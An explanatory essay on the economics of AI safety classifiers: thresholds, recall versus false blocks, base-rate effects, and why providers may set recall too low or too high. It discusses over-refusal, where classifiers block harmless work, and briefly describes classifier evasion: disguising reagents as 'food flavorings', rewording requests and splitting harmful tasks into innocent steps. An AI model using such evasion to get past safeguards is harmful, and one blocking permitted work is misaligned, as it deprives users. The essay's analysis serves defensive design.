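# How Deployment Economics Affect What AI Safety Classifiers Miss

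## Safety classifiers, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A safety classifier is an automated system that runs beside an AI model and scores users' requests or the model's answers for signs of harm. When the score is high enough, it triggers a response, such as a block or a fallback, in which a less capable model takes over the request. Providers, the companies that run large language models such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, use classifiers against misuse such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model, describes using classifiers alongside other defences, including training the model to decline dangerous requests and looking for patterns of misuse afterwards.

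Classifiers make two kinds of error. A false block stops or diverts something harmless, and a missed harm lets something harmful through. Providers can move a threshold to reduce one kind of error, but this increases the other. Users notice a false block at once, and some complain or switch to a competitor, while missed harm often falls on people other than the provider and its customers. A provider that considers only its own costs may therefore miss more harm than society would want. Whether it does depends partly on what the error rates mean, and they are easy to misread.

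### Where a classifier sits

In its guidance for developers, Google distinguishes input classifiers, which check what goes into a model, from output classifiers, which check what comes out. An input classifier can stop a request before the model writes anything. The input includes more than the user's last message. Anthropic says on a help page for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 that its checks review everything the model reads, including memory, web search results and files, so text the user never typed can trigger one.

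A classifier that reads only one side of a conversation can miss attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attackers who told a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings". To an output classifier that reads only the answer, the result would look something like a recipe. The Anthropic team addressed this with an exchange classifier, which reads the request first and then checks the answer in batches, in the context of the request, as the model writes it. This kind of classifier can block an answer partway through.

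Classifiers can also use the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe is a small statistical model trained to detect signs of harm in those numbers. Since the main model computes them anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues report that a simple probe needs several orders of magnitude less computation than even a small separate classifier.

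Providers often arrange classifiers in a cascade, where a cheap classifier screens all traffic and passes suspicious cases to a more expensive one. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a cascade for biology. A fast classifier picks out conversations about the subject, and a slower reasoning model then determines whether the user may see the answer. The system scans user messages, calls to external tools and the final output.

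### Blocks and refusals

Providers also train models to decline certain requests themselves. The model generates a refusal in the same way as any other answer, whereas a block comes from outside the model and takes effect whatever the model would have written.

OpenAI tested its trained refusals separately from its classifiers. On hard prompts from testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, the GPT-5 reasoning model on its own gave an acceptable answer 92.1% of the time. That left 7.9% of answers for other safeguards, including classifiers, to catch.

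A refusal by a classifier and a refusal by the model itself can look the same to a customer. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that Anthropic's programming interface returns the same signal, "refusal", for both, with a separate field to name the classifier that fired. That field can be empty, because some refusals map to no named category, according to *Refusals and fallback*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation. Complaints about "refusals" therefore mix two mechanisms that the provider controls differently. The provider can move a classifier's threshold without changing the model, but changing what the model itself declines usually requires more training.

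### Scores, thresholds and operating points

Most classifiers produce a score, and the threshold is the score above which they act. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write the rule for a probe on Google's Gemini models as follows: flag the request if

σ(f(X) + b) > τ

where X is the set of activations, f is the probe, b is a constant, σ is a function that squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and τ is the threshold.

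Some classifiers have no adjustable threshold. If a provider asks a language model whether a request is harmful, the model answers yes or no, and the provider can adjust the results only by rewording the question. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of filters for a local linguistic context, used the probability that the model gave to the first word or word fragment of its verdict as a score, which made the threshold adjustable.

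Four quantities describe how a classifier performs once the provider has chosen a threshold. The formulas for the three error measures follow Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, with "harmful" and "harmless" in place of their "positive" and "negative":

- Recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier catches: harmful cases flagged, divided by all harmful cases.
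- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags: harmless cases flagged, divided by all harmless cases.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful: harmful cases flagged, divided by all cases flagged.
- The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful. It is a property of the traffic, and the classifier has no influence on it.

Suppose a classifier gives five harmful messages scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. Of ten harmless messages, three score 0.85, 0.55 and 0.40, and the other seven score below 0.20. With the threshold at 0.87, the classifier catches two of the five harmful messages and flags no harmless ones, so recall is 40% and the false positive rate is zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 raises recall to 60% and the false positive rate to 10%. At 0.50 the rates are 80% and 20%, and at 0.25 they are 100% and 30%. Each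 pair of rates is an operating point. Plotting the points for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from the corner where the classifier flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything.

Researchers often summarize the whole curve by the area under it, which is 1.0 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guesswork. But a provider runs its classifier at one point on the curve, and a classifier with a large area can still be useless at that point. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a probe designed to predict whether an AI agent would carry out malicious instructions planted in its data. The area under the curve was 0.92, but at the threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent misbehaved. That zero deserves little weight, because 38 is a small sample and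 falls below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance. The false alarm rates on new cases may matter more in practice. Thresholds calibrated for 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20%, so a threshold gives the expected error rates only on traffic like the traffic used to set it.

Anthropic's researchers have tended to choose thresholds by starting from the false positive rate. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), they tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one with the highest recall on a collection of attacks, subject to limits on false positives. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then compared how well the classifiers withstood attack. This is a sensible way to compare systems, but as a deployment rule it would let the limit on false blocks determine recall. OpenAI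 says it prioritises recall over precision for its biology classifiers, and Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of both errors.

### Why most blocks are false when harm is rare

If a provider handles 10 million conversations a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, then 100 are harmful and 9,999,900 are harmless. A classifier with 90% recall catches 90 of the 100 harmful conversations and misses 10. The table shows the same day at two false positive rates.

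| | False positive rate 0.38% | False positive rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations caught | 90 | 90 |
| Harmful conversations missed | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless conversations blocked | about 38,000 | about 5,000 |
| False blocks per catch | about 420 | about 56 |
| Precision | 0.24% | 1.8% |

The base rate and the recall are assumptions. The two false positive rates are based on measurements at Anthropic. One is the increase in refusals that *Constitutional Classifiers* reports on 5,000 sampled conversations, and the other is the share of live queries that the later system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged. Both are shares of all traffic, including harmful traffic, so they approximate false positive rates only because so little of the traffic is harmful.

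Even the better system has a precision below 2%. The general formula, which appears in *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that monitor language models, shows why:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

When harm is rare, there are few harmful conversations to catch, but the number of false alarms stays near its maximum because the factor (1 − base rate) is close to 1. Better recall hardly improves precision. If the classifier caught all 100 harmful conversations, precision at a 0.05% false positive rate would rise only from 1.8% to just under 2%. For half of all blocks to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or nine in a million harmless conversations. If 1 in 1,000 conversations were harmful, the same classifier at the 0.05% rate would have a precision of 64%.

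Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for software that detects break-ins on computer networks. He assumed a million log records a day, of which 20 came from intruders, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. If a detector had perfect recall and raised one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms would be true. If recall dropped to 70%, 58% would still be true. But if there were 100 false alarms a day and only two real intrusions, about 2% of alarms would be true, and Axelsson thought nobody would bother to react to them.

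His security officer could ignore a false alarm, but when a classifier blocks automatically, every false alarm interrupts a user. Whether low precision is acceptable depends on the harm being prevented. Interrupting fifty-six conversations may be justified to stop one attempt to build a weapon, but not to stop a crude joke.

Precision measured in a laboratory test is a poor guide to precision in live traffic, because precision depends on the share of cases that are positive. Saito and Rehmsmeier compared two sets of 20 cases on which a classifier had the same recall (60%) and false positive rate (40%). Precision was 60% where half the cases were positive and 33% where a quarter were. OpenAI's system card gives a precision of about 65% for its biology monitor, but OpenAI measured it on borderline cases and on attacks that had beaten an earlier version. There is no reason to expect the share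 of harmful cases in such a set to match the share in ordinary use.

A false alarm rate per exchange should not be read as a rate per conversation, because a classifier that checks every exchange in a long conversation has many chances to be wrong. Gao calculates that a 5% false alarm rate per check becomes 40% over ten checks, if the errors are independent. In the example above, a rate of 0.05% per exchange over ten exchanges would become 0.5% per conversation, or nearly 50,000 false blocks a day instead of 5,000. Real errors tend to cluster in the same conversations, so the true figure would probably be lower.

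The rarity of harmful conversations also makes missed harms harder to measure than false positives. Because harmless traffic is plentiful, a provider can estimate the false positive rate from a few thousand ordinary conversations. The ten missed harms are among almost ten million conversations that the classifier let pass, so a reviewer sampling at random would read about a million conversations for each harm found. Providers therefore estimate recall on collections of attacks they have built or bought, which may not resemble real attacks.

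### Three ways to reduce false blocks

A threshold enforces a policy line, the written statement of which content counts as harmful. In July 2026 Anthropic published its policy line for cybersecurity on Claude Fable 5. It divides requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use ("dual use" means helpful to attackers and defenders alike). The company aims to block everything in the prohibited and high-risk groups. It also blocks a large part of the low-risk group as a safety margin, so that fewer dangerous requests get through. It can widen or narrow that margin without changing the written categories.

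A provider that wants fewer false blocks can raise the threshold, build a more accurate classifier or redraw the policy line. Users may notice no difference between the three, but they affect missed harm quite differently. Suppose the provider in the example, which has 5,000 false blocks and 90 catches a day, wants to cut false blocks to 2,000.

If a company raises the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90, the 3,000 harmless conversations that scored between those values go through. So do any harmful ones in that range. If 12 of 100 harmful conversations scored there, recall falls from 90% to 78%, even though the classifier still gives every conversation the same score. Raising the threshold can never increase recall, and recall stays the same only if no harmful conversation scores between the old threshold and the new one.

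The provider could instead retrain the classifier. Suppose many of the false blocks come from pharmacy students with coursework questions, and the provider adds thousands of such questions to the training data, labelled harmless. The new classifier gives these questions low scores and still gives harmful requests high ones. False blocks fall to 2,000 and recall stays at 90%. Because retraining has moved the whole curve, the provider could also have kept the 5,000 false blocks and picked a threshold with higher recall.

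When a provider changes its definition of harmful, it also changes what the error rates measure. Suppose the old rule treated any explanation of how nerve agents affect the body as harmful, and 40 of the day's 100 harmful conversations were of this kind. The provider decides to allow textbook pharmacology and prohibit only help with making or using the agents. After it retrains the classifier on the new rule, both the textbook questions and the harmless ones that resembled them stop triggering it. The classifier catches 54 of the 60 conversations that still count as harmful, so recall is still 90%. Measured against the old rule, recall has fallen to 54%, because the 40 conversations that used to count as harmful now pass. Whether the change made the world less safe depends on whether those 40 conversations were dangerous, which error rates don't measure.

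Real announcements tend to combine these changes. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that an update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Staff rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt benign uses, produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. A diagram shows the boundary shifted so that more requests pass. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no recall figures from before or after the update. The 85% reduction could come mostly from better discrimination, which doesn't reduce safety, or partly from a narrower margin, which probably does. Only recall figures for the old and new classifiers, measured on the same harmful requests, would distinguish between these explanations.

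## The argument that providers will set recall too low

The argument that providers will miss too much harm starts from a rule for choosing a classifier's threshold, which is to assign a loss to each kind of error and pick the threshold that minimizes the total. A provider bears only part of that total loss, so the threshold that is best for the provider may not be best for society.

### The threshold that minimises cost

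Suppose a false block costs c and a missed harm costs H, and a classifier estimates that a conversation has probability p of being harmful. Blocking it is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × c. Letting it through is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of that choice is p × H. Blocking is cheaper when

p × H > (1 − p) × c

and therefore when

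p > c ÷ (c + H)

If a missed harm is 99 times as bad as a false block, the provider should block any conversation with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. About 99 in 100 of the conversations just above that threshold are harmless, but blocking them is still the right decision at that ratio.

The formula comes from the literature on cost-sensitive classification. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version in which correct decisions can also have costs or benefits. It shows that the best decision depends on a single number, which here is the ratio of H to c. A provider that doubts its dollar figures can therefore still choose a good threshold if it knows how many false blocks it would accept to prevent one missed harm.

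Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, plus the 2% the bank would have earned. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud, while approving one costs the bank the whole amount. On a $1,000 payment, a wrong refusal therefore leaves the bank $40 worse off than approval would have, and a wrong approval leaves it $1,020 worse off than refusal. The formula gives 40 ÷ 1,060, so the bank should refuse the payment if the chance of fraud is above 3.8%.

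### The same rule on the ROC curve

Classifier scores are often not true probabilities, so it helps to restate the rule in terms of how often each score occurs. The likelihood ratio of a score is its frequency among harmful conversations divided by its frequency among harmless ones. By Bayes' theorem,

p ÷ (1 − p) = likelihood ratio × base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)

and the provider should therefore block when

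likelihood ratio > (c ÷ H) × (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate

When harm is rare but serious, the large H makes c ÷ H very small, which favours blocking, but the low base rate makes the other fraction on the right-hand side very large, which weighs against it.

The likelihood ratio at a threshold is also the slope of the ROC curve at that point, which is the recall gained per unit increase in the false positive rate. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, use this slope to find the best operating point. In their example, negative cases outnumber positive ones five to one. If both errors are equally bad, the best point is where the slope is 5. If a missed case is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the best point moves to where the slope is 1/5, which has higher recall and more false alarms.

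Suppose a safety classifier's scores are normally distributed, with mean 0 for harmless conversations, mean 3 for harmful ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. One conversation in 100,000 is harmful, a false block costs $1, and a missed harm costs $100,000. All of these numbers are invented to show how the rule works.

The rarity of harm almost exactly cancels its cost here, so the right-hand side of the rule is about 1. The best threshold is the score at which the two curves cross, 1.5. At that threshold, recall is about 93% and the false positive rate is 6.7%. As a probability, the threshold is 1 in 100,001, almost the same as the base rate, so the cheapest policy is to block every conversation that looks more suspicious than average. If the service handles 10 million conversations a day, as in the earlier example, it blocks about 668,000 harmless ones and misses about 7 of the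 100 harmful ones. Each kind of error costs about $670,000 a day, for a total of $1.34 million.

### Capping false positives instead

Anthropic's researchers used the Neyman-Pearson rule, which limits false positives and takes the highest recall within that limit, without assigning costs to errors. The AI company Reflection AI used a cap of this kind for a probe that detects cyber misuse. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless conversations. At that threshold, it detected 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test data. They want a low false positive rate because blocking too many conversations makes a service unusable.

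A cap on false positives is attractive when the costs of errors are hard to state. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, write that assigning a cost to each error can be "difficult or immoral". *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) gives the example of medical screening, where an error can cause anxiety and pain. The cap is also easy to check on ordinary traffic.

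But a cap still involves a judgment about costs. Feng and colleagues explain that the cost rule and the Neyman-Pearson rule both set a threshold on the same probability. For any cap, we can therefore calculate the ratio of costs that would give the same threshold. The table does this for the invented example.

| Cap on false positive rate | Recall | Implied cost of a missed harm, in false blocks |
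|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | about 65,000 |
| 1% | 75% | about 8,400 |
| 0.1% | 46% | about 850 |

A provider that adopts the 0.1% cap acts as if preventing one missed harm were worth 850 false blocks, although in this example it is worth 100,000. The implied value falls as harmful conversations become more common. If their share grew a hundredfold, to 1 in 1,000, a provider that kept the same cap would be acting as if preventing one missed harm were worth only about 8.5 false blocks.

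Choosing which error to cap is also a judgment. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) describes a version of the rule that limits missed cases and then minimizes false positives. If the provider in the example decided to miss no more than 5% of harmful conversations, it would have to accept a false positive rate of 8.8%.

A strict cap on false positives can change which classifier looks best. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compared safety classifiers that reason before giving a verdict with classifiers that answer directly. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but at a 1% false positive rate, it cut one classifier's recall from 40.0% to 13.8%.

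### The argument in four premises

The argument that providers will set recall too low can be written as follows:

1. The provider chooses the threshold that minimises its own costs.
2. It bears most of the cost of false blocks.
3. It bears a smaller share of the cost of missed harms.
4. The accuracy of the classifier and the response to a flag stay the same.

If all four premises are true, the provider will choose a higher threshold than the one that minimises the total loss to everyone, and will miss more harm. The last premise rules out a better classifier or a milder response, so the provider can adjust only the threshold.

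The threshold for Elkan's bank depends heavily on how much of the fraud loss the bank bears. It was 3.8% because the bank pays for fraud itself. If the law let the bank pass 99% of the loss on to cardholders, approving a fraudulent $1,000 payment would lose it $10 and forgo the $20 benefit of stopping a fraudster, leaving it only $30 worse off than refusing the payment. The threshold would rise to 40 ÷ 70, or 57%. The bank would then minimise its own costs by approving some payments that were more likely than not to be fraudulent.

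AI providers may be closer to this second bank. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of evidence on general-purpose AI, describes a market failure in which companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Many potential victims are also third parties. One of the report's examples is non-consensual intimate imagery, where the people depicted suffer psychological and social harm.

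A provider may bear some of these costs even if no victim can sue it. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a company that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. Only the firms pay for accidents, but the company still has a reason to invest in safety because it can charge them more for access to a safer model. It may still invest too little, since the fees do not repay it for all the benefits. The competing firms tend to invest more than would maximise their joint profits, because a firm with lower accident costs can take business from its rivals. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that companies improve safety by buying training data, without making the product less useful. His results are therefore relevant to who pays for harm, but provide little evidence about how a company would trade recall against false blocks.

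### Why the ratio of the two shares matters

Users and society lose from false blocks as well. A biologist whose legitimate question triggers a block loses time, and if the work matters to others, they lose something too. The provider feels these losses only so far as they affect its revenue or costs. If it bears a share f of the cost of false blocks and a share m of the cost of missed harms, it will block when

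p > fc ÷ (fc + mH)

On the ROC curve, the provider's threshold for the likelihood ratio is f ÷ m times the one that is best for society, so the provider misses too much harm whenever m is smaller than f. A provider that bears 1% of both costs chooses the same threshold as one that bears all of both. The table applies this to the invented example, with 10 million conversations a day.

| Provider's share of false-block costs | Provider's share of missed-harm costs | Recall | False positive rate | Total cost to society per day |
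|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 93% | 6.7% | $1.34 million |
| 100% | 1% | 49% | 0.12% | $5.15 million |
| 20% | 1% | 69% | 0.62% | $3.14 million |
| 1% | 1% | 93% | 6.7% | $1.34 million |
| 1% | 10% | 99% | 23% | $2.44 million |

A provider that bears the full cost of false blocks but only 1% of the cost of missed harms raises its threshold from 1.5 to about 3.04. Its own costs fall from about $675,000 a day to about $63,000, but it misses 51 harmful conversations instead of 7, and the total cost to society nearly quadruples.

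If the provider bears only a fifth of the cost of false blocks, recall is still too low, but the loss to society is smaller. In the last row, the provider bears a larger share of the cost of missed harms than of the cost of false blocks, and it blocks far too much. This might happen if users couldn't switch to another provider and the provider feared lawsuits or bad publicity.

*Beyond Private or Public* (2025) describes a similar tendency to restrict too much. In its economic model, a provider limits access to its language model more than would be best for society because it ignores the benefits to users and other people. The economic model covers access in general and does not include a safety classifier. Its result also depends on the assumption that limiting access cuts off mostly beneficial effects on others, which is doubtful for requests that might be dangerous. Still, it shows that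 a provider that neglects other people's interests can be too cautious as well as not cautious enough.

The argument needs evidence about how much of the loss from missed harms, and how much of the loss from false blocks, falls on providers. Showing that providers escape most of the loss from missed harms is not enough, because they may also escape much of the loss from false blocks.

### Poorly calibrated scores

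The formula p > c ÷ (c + H) works only if p is accurate. *To do or not to do* (2021), a paper on cost-sensitive decisions, points out that the formula needs calibrated probabilities, not just scores that rank cases correctly. If a classifier is calibrated, then, for example, 70% of the conversations it gives a 70% probability of being harmful are harmful.

Safety classifiers have done badly on this measure. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine language models used as safety classifiers on 12 public datasets and measured the average gap between how confident each classifier was and how often it was right. The average gap was 14.4% for the best classifier of prompts and 11.4% for the best classifier of answers. Several of the classifiers gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. *Safety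 Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate classifiers it tested but gave less reliable probabilities than some others. These errors are too large for anyone to apply a threshold of 1 in 100,000 directly to the classifiers' probabilities.

Part of the problem is easy to correct. Developers often train classifiers on data in which harm is much more common than in real traffic, which inflates the probabilities. Elkan gives a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another if nothing else about the cases has changed. If half of the training examples were harmful, a score of 0.99 would correspond to a probability of about 0.1% in traffic where 1 in 100,000 conversations is harmful. In the invented example, a threshold of 0.50 on a classifier trained this way would minimise the cost to society, but the provider that bears 1% of the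 cost of missed harms would set it at 0.99.

A provider can also ignore the probabilities and choose an operating point from measured error rates, but it then needs test data that resemble its own traffic. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested this on four fairly small, older language models. They set the threshold of a detector called MTK to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless prompts. On harmless prompts from real users, the same threshold flagged 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model. When they reset the threshold using real users' prompts, the false positive rate returned to about 5% or less, but on Llama 2, average detection across 12 kinds of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%.

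*UniGuard* (2026) describes a similar failure in a classifier that decides a case only when it is confident enough and passes the rest to a human or a stronger model. The confidence threshold was meant to let the classifier decide at least 80% of cases. On three new benchmarks it decided only 34% to 42%, unless its training included a step to improve calibration.

Poor calibration can raise or lower recall, so it doesn't by itself support the claim that providers miss too much. In the experiment by Tehabsim and colleagues, the badly chosen threshold caught more attacks than the corrected one. But missed harms are much harder to find than false blocks, so a provider is more likely to notice a threshold that is too low than one that is too high. Corrections will probably tend to raise thresholds, even at a provider that cares equally about both errors.

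### Attackers who adapt

The cost rule treats the base rate and the scores of harmful conversations as given, although attackers can change both in response to the classifier. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003), in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared the cost rule with a game-theoretic method that accounts for attackers' responses. They found that the cost rule often made a detector too strict or too lenient, and that firms usually had lower costs with the game-theoretic method. However, that method requires estimates of attackers' gains and losses, which are hard to obtain. A reply, *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, argues that ordinary decision analysis can often handle strategic opponents just as well. If so, a provider could perhaps keep the cost rule but estimate recall for attackers who already know about the classifier.

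In the invented example, evasion widens the gap in recall between the provider's threshold and the one that is best for society. Suppose attackers learn to reword their requests, and the average score of a harmful conversation falls from 3 to 2. If nobody changes the threshold, recall falls from 93% to 69% at the threshold that was best for society, and from 49% to 15% at the one chosen by a provider that bears 1% of the harm. If both thresholds are then chosen again, the best one for society is lower than before, with 84% recall and a 16% false positive rate. The provider raises its threshold and catches only about 10% of harmful conversations, because catching more with the weaker classifier would mean too many false blocks for each catch.

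A low threshold can also discourage attacks. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019) explains that a low threshold forces attackers to use less effective methods to stay hidden, while a high one lets them use more powerful attacks. The cost rule counts only the attacks that the classifier catches, not those that become weaker or never happen. Most of this extra benefit goes to potential victims, so a provider that considers only its own costs would undervalue it too. The benefit to society is smaller if attackers move to another company's model.

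### Costs that do not add up

The formula unrealistically assumes that every false block costs c and every missed harm costs H, however many there are. A user who meets one false block in a thousand conversations may ignore it, but a user who meets one in every fifteen will probably leave. The cost of a false block therefore rises with the false positive rate, so the true optimum in the example would have a false positive rate below 6.7% and recall below 93%. The rule still works if c and H stand for the costs of one more false block and one more missed harm at the current operating point. The ratio of the two shares matters in the same way, but the gap could be much larger or smaller.

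The harm from missed attempts is also not proportional to their number. An attacker may need only one success, in which case catching nine attempts out of ten prevents nothing unless the provider also bans the account. If each attempt had an independent 93% chance of being caught, an attacker who tried ten times would have about an even chance of getting through at least once. At 49% recall, success would be almost certain. But if an attacker already has a set of instructions, missing a second request for them does little further harm.

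Attackers can also divide a harmful task into steps that look innocent, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among the known ways around safeguards. Each step may have such a low probability of harm that the cost rule would let it pass, even with the full value of H. A provider that paid for every missed harm would still miss this kind of attack if its classifier assessed each conversation separately.

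## What a false block costs the provider

The second premise of the argument is that the provider bears most of the cost of false blocks. That depends on how users react. A student whose chemistry question triggers a block might end the session, cancel a subscription or write to customer support. A business customer whose automated process stops because of a block might choose another provider when its contract ends.

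Most user reactions to a false block leave a record within days. Abandoned sessions appear in the logs at once, support tickets soon follow, and monthly subscribers can cancel before their next payment. A product team responsible for retention and complaints can compare counts of these events before and after a threshold changes, but harms the classifier misses rarely leave such a record.

### Support and review

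Staff costs are the easiest to calculate. Suppose a person spends three minutes checking each flag. The example had about 5,000 false blocks a day at the lower false positive rate and about 38,000 at the higher one.

| Flags a day | Review hours a day | Reviewers needed each day | Staff needed if each works five days a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 250 | about 31 | about 44 |
| 38,000 | 1,900 | about 238 | about 333 |

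The table assumes that reviewers spend all of an eight-hour day on flags. If an hour of their time costs $30, each flag costs $1.50 to check, and the yearly total is about $2.7 million at the lower rate and $20.8 million at the higher one. Since precision is below 2% in both cases, nearly all of that money is spent on reviewing harmless conversations.

A provider can avoid most of this expense by letting the classifier block automatically, without a person approving each decision. Checking one flag in a hundred would take 2.5 hours a day at the lower rate. The provider could also review only the cases that users appeal. If 2% of the 5,000 affected users appealed and each appeal took ten minutes, review would take about 17 hours a day. A provider that makes appeals difficult spends even less, but false blocks then harm its users more. Running the classifier also takes computing power, but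 the provider pays for that on every conversation, flagged or not.

### Broken workflows and lost contracts

A person can reword a blocked question, but a program that sends thousands of requests usually can't. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Feldmann and Gosain, 2026) compared how strictly chatbots moderate sensitive statements. The researchers wanted to use Gemini 2.5 Flash as one of the judges, but according to a summary by Lantern, it blocked every attempt for safety reasons, even though it only had to judge how heavily moderated an answer was. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed all of the judging.

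Kireyev (2026) had a similar problem in *RAW*, a study of how users react to refusals. He was using an OpenAI model to label refusals, and OpenAI's content filter rejected some of the requests. For those cases he used labels from WildGuard, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Both examples are small, but in each a customer with harmless work got it done with another developer's model.

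Long automated processes make the problem worse. If a process sends 200 requests and each has a 0.05% chance of a false block, about 9.5% of runs will have at least one false block, assuming the errors are independent. At 0.38% per request, the figure is 53%. If the process can't continue without the missing answer, the customer sees a failure rate far above the provider's per-request rate.

Flags can also affect a business customer's whole account. OpenAI tells developers that an organisation whose requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach a high risk level will receive an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. OpenAI may also hold back an answer while it runs extra checks. A customer can attach an identifier to each of its users so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole organisation,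 but OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an identifier. A company that builds a product on the model could therefore lose users because of a mistaken flag, which gives it a reason to keep a second supplier. It is hard to establish how often providers lose contracts this way, because companies rarely explain in public why they changed supplier.

Providers may already be more lenient with developers. Lipphardt and colleagues sent the same sensitive statements to ChatGPT and Gemini through the consumer websites and through the programming interfaces that developers use. The websites were consistently stricter. Perhaps providers expect false blocks to lose them more business among developers, who can often switch to a rival easily. They may also expect developers to add their own filters, or want more protection for a general public that includes children. The result fits poorly with the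 idea that fear of annoying consumers keeps safeguards loose.

### What users do after a refusal

The best evidence on user behaviour comes from Kireyev. Because language models are partly random, the same model can refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev used this to compare what users did after a refusal with what they did after an answer, in two public collections of real conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, which together cover 15 models. He adjusted for the content of the user's first message and for the risk score that a moderation tool gave it.

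Kireyev measured whether users wrote again after the model's first answer. He had enough data for a precise estimate in 13 combinations of model and traffic. In seven, a refusal reduced the share of users who wrote again by about 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. The table gives some of the WildChat results.

| Model | Traffic | Effect of a refusal, in percentage points |
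|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Riskier sample | −17.4 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | Riskier sample | −13.4 |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | Riskier sample | −9.8 |
| GPT-4o | General | −7.6 |
| GPT-4o | Riskier sample | −2.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Riskier sample | −0.2 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Riskier sample | +8.2 (not distinguishable from zero) |

The two GPT-4o rows use the same model version, so how much a refusal hurts the provider depends partly on who is using the model. The GPT-3.5-turbo users were unusually persistent. After a refusal, they tried the same request again or pushed it further in 78% of their follow-up messages that contained text. More messages after a block are therefore not always good for the provider or for safety.

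Comparing refused and answered conversations without adjusting for the prompts can greatly exaggerate how many users refusals drive away. Users of the model Koala-13b were 21 percentage points less likely to write again after a refusal than after an answer. After Kireyev adjusted for the prompts, the gap shrank to about 3 points, which he could not distinguish from zero. People who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner even if the model answers them. A product team that skipped this adjustment would blame the safeguards for departures they didn't cause, and might raise a classifier's threshold for very little benefit. Kireyev estimates that labelling 30,000 conversations for the adjustment costs about $9, although the method works badly for models that refuse so predictably that they answer few similar prompts.

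These results measure the end of a conversation, and many people who end one will return the next day. Kireyev warns that users of the two sources tend to be enthusiasts and testers, so the figures may not apply to consumer products. All the prompts he analysed had at least a slight risk score, and some of the refusals were presumably correct. He cites a study of a banking chatbot in which about 45% of long-term abandonments followed a single failure to make progress. A provider can't use that figure to work out how likely a failure is to make someone leave, because it leaves out the failures after which people stayed.

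To estimate the cost of friction, a provider needs to know how often a false block leads to a cancellation. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and would otherwise have stayed for another year, so a cancellation loses $240 in revenue. If one false block in 1,000 leads to a cancellation, the average loss is 24 cents per block. If one in 100 does, the loss is $2.40. Lost subscriptions would cost more than checking every flag by hand if more than about one false block in 160 led to a cancellation. The prices are invented, but they show how much the loss depends on the cancellation rate, which studies of single conversations can't measure.

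### Votes and ratings

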